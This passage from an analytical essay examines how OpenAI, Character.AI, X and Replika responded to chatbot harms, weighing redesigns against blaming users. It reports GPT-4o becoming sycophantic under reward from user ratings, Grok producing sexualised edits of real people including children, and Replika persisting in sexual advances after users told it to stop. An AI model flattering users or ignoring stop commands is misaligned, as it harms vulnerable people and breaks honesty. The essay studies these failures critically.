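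In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its own approach, which had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mechanism. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

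Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call". It wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its responsibility, and it promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a launch.

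Accepting blame was easy for OpenAI in this case because it had a better, earlier version ready and many customers wanted it back. The rollback left some problems in place, and in August OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependence.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

OpenAI made that admission in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which also introduced break reminders. During a long session, a pop-up asks whether it is a good time for a break and offers a button to keep chatting. The reminder is an individual remedy because it leaves the chatbot's replies unchanged and relies on the user to stop.

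Larger changes followed the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. On August 26, the day they sued, OpenAI promised parental controls in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it set out a 120-day plan that included sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer and, in OpenAI's tests, follow safety rules more consistently. The company launched the parental controls on September 29.

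The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) notes that the controls came after the lawsuit, but the lawsuit may have changed their timing more than their content. OpenAI wrote that the work was already underway. It had an obvious reason to write this while facing a lawsuit, but the August 4 post shows that it had at least started on related changes three weeks before the suit. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the family was not the only source of pressure.

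ChatGPT's parental controls change the product but also give parents new responsibilities. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, ChatGPT automatically reduces content such as sexual or violent role-play, and the parent can set hours when the teenager cannot use it. If the system detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent. These protections depend on the link, which the teenager has to accept and can later remove, although the parent then gets a notice. The controls therefore do little for a teenager whose parents don't know about the chatbot.

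Age prediction moves some of this work back to the company. OpenAI announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) on September 16 and began the rollout on January 20, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as the hours when it is active. If the account appears to belong to a minor, or if the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for teenagers without waiting for a parent to act. An adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access with a selfie. These mistakes inconvenience adults, whereas the earlier arrangement left more of the risk with teenagers.

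Between these two launches, in November 2025, OpenAI told a court that Adam had misused ChatGPT, partly by breaking an age rule that required a parent's permission. Two months later, the company began to estimate users' ages itself. The accusation did not stop the design work, and although it could have slowed that work, nothing in the dates suggests it did. The lawyers who wrote the filing were presumably not the people building the age model.

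OpenAI was still redesigning ChatGPT long after the first lawsuit. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a planned feature that would let adults name someone to be notified if they seemed to need support. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates for risks that emerge gradually. That was more than eight months after OpenAI admitted its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

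### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI took longer than OpenAI to make its largest change, even though its first response was about the product. When Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 over her son's death, the company posted its condolences and announced new safety features. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes one that was meant to respond when a user typed words related to suicide. Futurism reported that the promised hotline pop-up rarely appeared when its journalists tested the app.

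Character.AI then promised both remedies aimed at individual users and changes to the system itself. It would revise the disclaimer that chats are not real, notify users after an hour, and give teenagers a separate model with stricter limits. The teen model arrived in December, amid a second lawsuit that included a claim that a chatbot had hinted it was acceptable for a child to kill their parents. According to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company had developed the model over the previous month, so the work may well have begun before that suit.

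On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company also introduced a new age-checking system. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the chat restriction affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, or roughly 2 million people. Giving up this many users is better evidence of good faith than adding a disclaimer.

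Still, in explaining the decision, Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Two US senators had announced legislation on AI companions the day before. By referring to controls that work perfectly, the company also conceded that better filters might not be enough, because the harm could come from the format itself.

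Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms that Character.AI's age limit took effect on November 25 and that teenagers kept access to other parts of the app. How well the limit works depends on the age checks, which raised questions immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

Character.AI limited open-ended chat thirteen months after the first lawsuit. Its public response to the lawsuit had not blamed the boy, so blame is a poor explanation for the delay. More plausibly, smaller measures, such as the disclaimer, the hourly notice and the teen model, reduced the pressure for a larger one. That would resemble the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which modest voluntary programs weakened demand for strict rules. But the company may also have needed time to learn that these measures were inadequate.

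### Grok and the edited photographs

X blamed users before it changed Grok. In late 2025, people on the social network began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it edited some of the photographs to undress the people in them, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

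After nearly a week of criticism, X's safety team wrote on January 3, 2026, that anyone who got Grok to produce illegal material would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Elon Musk, who controls X, had already taken the same position, Lawfare reports. In comparing these users to uploaders, X ignored the fact that Grok made the pictures. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) notes that the statement contained no apology for how Grok worked.

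X next restricted image creation to paying subscribers. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called this "monetizing abuse", according to *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The restriction is consistent with a policy of punishing users, since paying customers are easier to trace, but it did not stop Grok from making the images.

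Meanwhile, the British data protection regulator said on January 7 that it had contacted X and xAI, Grok's developer, and the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, reports that California's attorney general also began an investigation and that several countries blocked Grok or opened investigations of their own.

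On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the limits also applied to paying subscribers. The announcement came 11 days after the statement that blamed users and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation.

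X based some of its limits on local law, saying it would block the creation of images of people in underwear or similar clothing where such images were illegal. The product and the company's statements about users were the same everywhere, so neither can explain why the block applied only in some countries. This is the best evidence in the four episodes that legal pressure affected a design.

Taylor Wessing cites reports that the morning after the safeguard was announced, users in Britain, France and Belgium could still get swimwear pictures of real people.

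The European Union has since regulated the product. From December 2, 2026, its AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual and intimate images (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). For intimate images, the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) covers realistic material about an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Providers can break the ban by placing such a system on the market, and users can break it by using one.

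According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers must build adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, into a system before offering it in the EU. A provider that only warned its users would therefore not comply. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of existing ones. In Vergnolle's view, the Digital Services Act's existing framework for systemic risks on large platforms should have helped prevent the scandal. Enforcement is also slow. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it. If regulators' attention caused X's change in January, it did so long before anyone could have imposed a penalty.

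### Measured effects of warnings and safeguards

Knowing when a company launched a change does not show whether it made anyone safer. The most detailed figures on the effects of a change come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports how an update to GPT-5 affected replies that fell short of the company's guidelines.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in ordinary use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Compliance in automated tests, before and after |
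|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

These improvements are large, even by the clinicians' lower estimates. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other figures are relative to an earlier GPT-5, which may explain part of the difference. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings. The test conversations were deliberately hard, so the compliance scores are not representative of typical chats.

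But OpenAI chose the guidelines and did the measuring itself. It assessed the replies but not what happened to the people who received them. A 65% fall also leaves 35 of every 100 undesired replies in place. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that would be 1.35 million people, so even a low failure rate could affect many of them.

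OpenAI lists break reminders among the same changes but gives no figure for their effect. It could measure this fairly easily by showing the reminders to a random subset of users, since it already tests new models on small groups this way. Results from gambling are not encouraging. Auer and Griffiths found that players continued in over 98% of the long sessions where they saw a more detailed pop-up. There is also little reason to expect standing disclaimers to work, because *The Transparency Trap* suggests that readers may stop noticing them.

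Reminders are also meant to shorten sessions, while retraining is meant to improve replies. Either could succeed without achieving the other's aim, so a fair comparison would need a common outcome. OpenAI's figures support the redesign but do not show that it reduces dependence or injury more than a reminder would.

User reviews give some idea of what happens when people try and fail to control a product themselves. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of the companion app Replika, written between 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classified as negative. A language model picked out 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and human annotators confirmed 800.

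Of the 800 reviews, 177 complained that the chatbot persisted in the behavior, and 85 reported safety measures that failed, such as when the chatbot ignored the user's chosen relationship setting or a command to stop. These users had done what a company might ask of them. A further 93 complained of sexually suggestive marketing, which a user's own messages could hardly have caused.

Reviews do not include the conversations, so some reviewers may have encouraged the chatbot more than they admitted. The 800 complaints make up about 2% of the negative reviews and are weak evidence of how common the problem was among all users. But many strangers described the same behavior, and the obvious thing they have in common is the product. This makes it less plausible that the fault usually lay with the customer, as a Replika moderator reportedly suggested to one of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed.

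Redesign can also hurt users, since a company can change a product for everyone overnight and remove something many of them value. Namvarpour and colleagues mention that Replika's removal of erotic role-play was controversial, and that changes to a companion's behavior have distressed people who were attached to it.

### Responses across a larger set of incidents

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked for patterns in 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. Only five were official statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledged what had happened, and none of those gave details of what the company had learned or would do differently.

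Other companies replied only when a journalist or regulator asked, and they often blamed a third party or the user. For example, an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson answered that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. This may have been true, but it moved attention from the developer's claims to the hospital's settings.

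Richards and colleagues conclude that large technology companies engaged with harm to users when a regulator had jurisdiction, and otherwise did so superficially or not at all. They base this on seven incidents in which the same company had built and deployed the system. In three, authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trading and data laws. In most of the other four, the company did little, such as acknowledging the problem or temporarily disabling a feature. Microsoft, for example, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. By contrast, it opened an official investigation within a month when one of its products harmed an organization rather than users.

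Seven cases is a very small sample, and the comparison is partly circular because being held to account is itself one of the responses it was meant to explain. The database also depends on English-language news and on what a few active contributors submit, and a response is not necessarily a design change. The result is consistent with the Grok episode, in which X moved from warnings to technical limits as regulators stepped in.

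Some of the strongest public demands for action on deepfakes, however, came after incidents in which nobody could identify the developer or deployer. When fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents, police and legislators became involved. But the resulting proposals were almost entirely about punishing whoever made or shared such images, and barely addressed the social media companies whose services helped hide them. This focus on individual offenders came from victims and lawmakers, and no company had to encourage it. The new EU ban is broader because it also covers the provider of the tool.

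### Whether blame slows redesign

These episodes count against the simplest version of the theory, that companies that blame users don't change their products. X blamed users but limited Grok within two weeks. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT both before and after it accused Adam Raine of misuse. Character.AI blamed nobody in its first response, yet it took more than a year to end open-ended chat for minors.

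The speeds are not really comparable, because some changes were harder to make than others. OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, but it had to build and test a way of estimating age. Blocking one kind of image edit is probably easier than replacing a companion app's main feature for teenagers or checking which users are teenagers. The speeds also depend on the starting date, since X looks quick counting from its statement of January 3 but slower counting from the first images in 2025.

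Outside pressure could also hide a real effect of blaming users. A shocking incident attracts reporters, lawyers and regulators, who give a company reasons both to blame users and to change the product. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies face strong pressure after an incident and 100 face weak pressure.

| | Companies that blame users | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign under strong pressure | 56 of 80 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
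| Redesign under weak pressure | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Redesign overall | 58 of 100 (58%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

In this example, companies that blame users redesign less often than other companies under the same pressure. They still redesign more often overall, because most of them are under strong pressure. An observer who ignored pressure would therefore conclude that blaming users goes with more redesign.

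Four episodes are far too few to make this adjustment, and in none of them did a company blame users without outside pressure. Grok comes closest, because X had announced no fix when it issued its first statement and imposed serious limits only after regulators acted. X may have blamed users instead of redesigning Grok until outsiders refused to accept that. It is also possible that X would have done nothing before regulators acted, whether or not it blamed users, or that it needed those 11 days to build a filter.

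The episodes also became famous because people complained, sued or investigated. A case like Nora's might never become public. If the company left its canning advice unchanged and told her that she should have read the warning, there would probably be no news report, lawsuit or product announcement about it.
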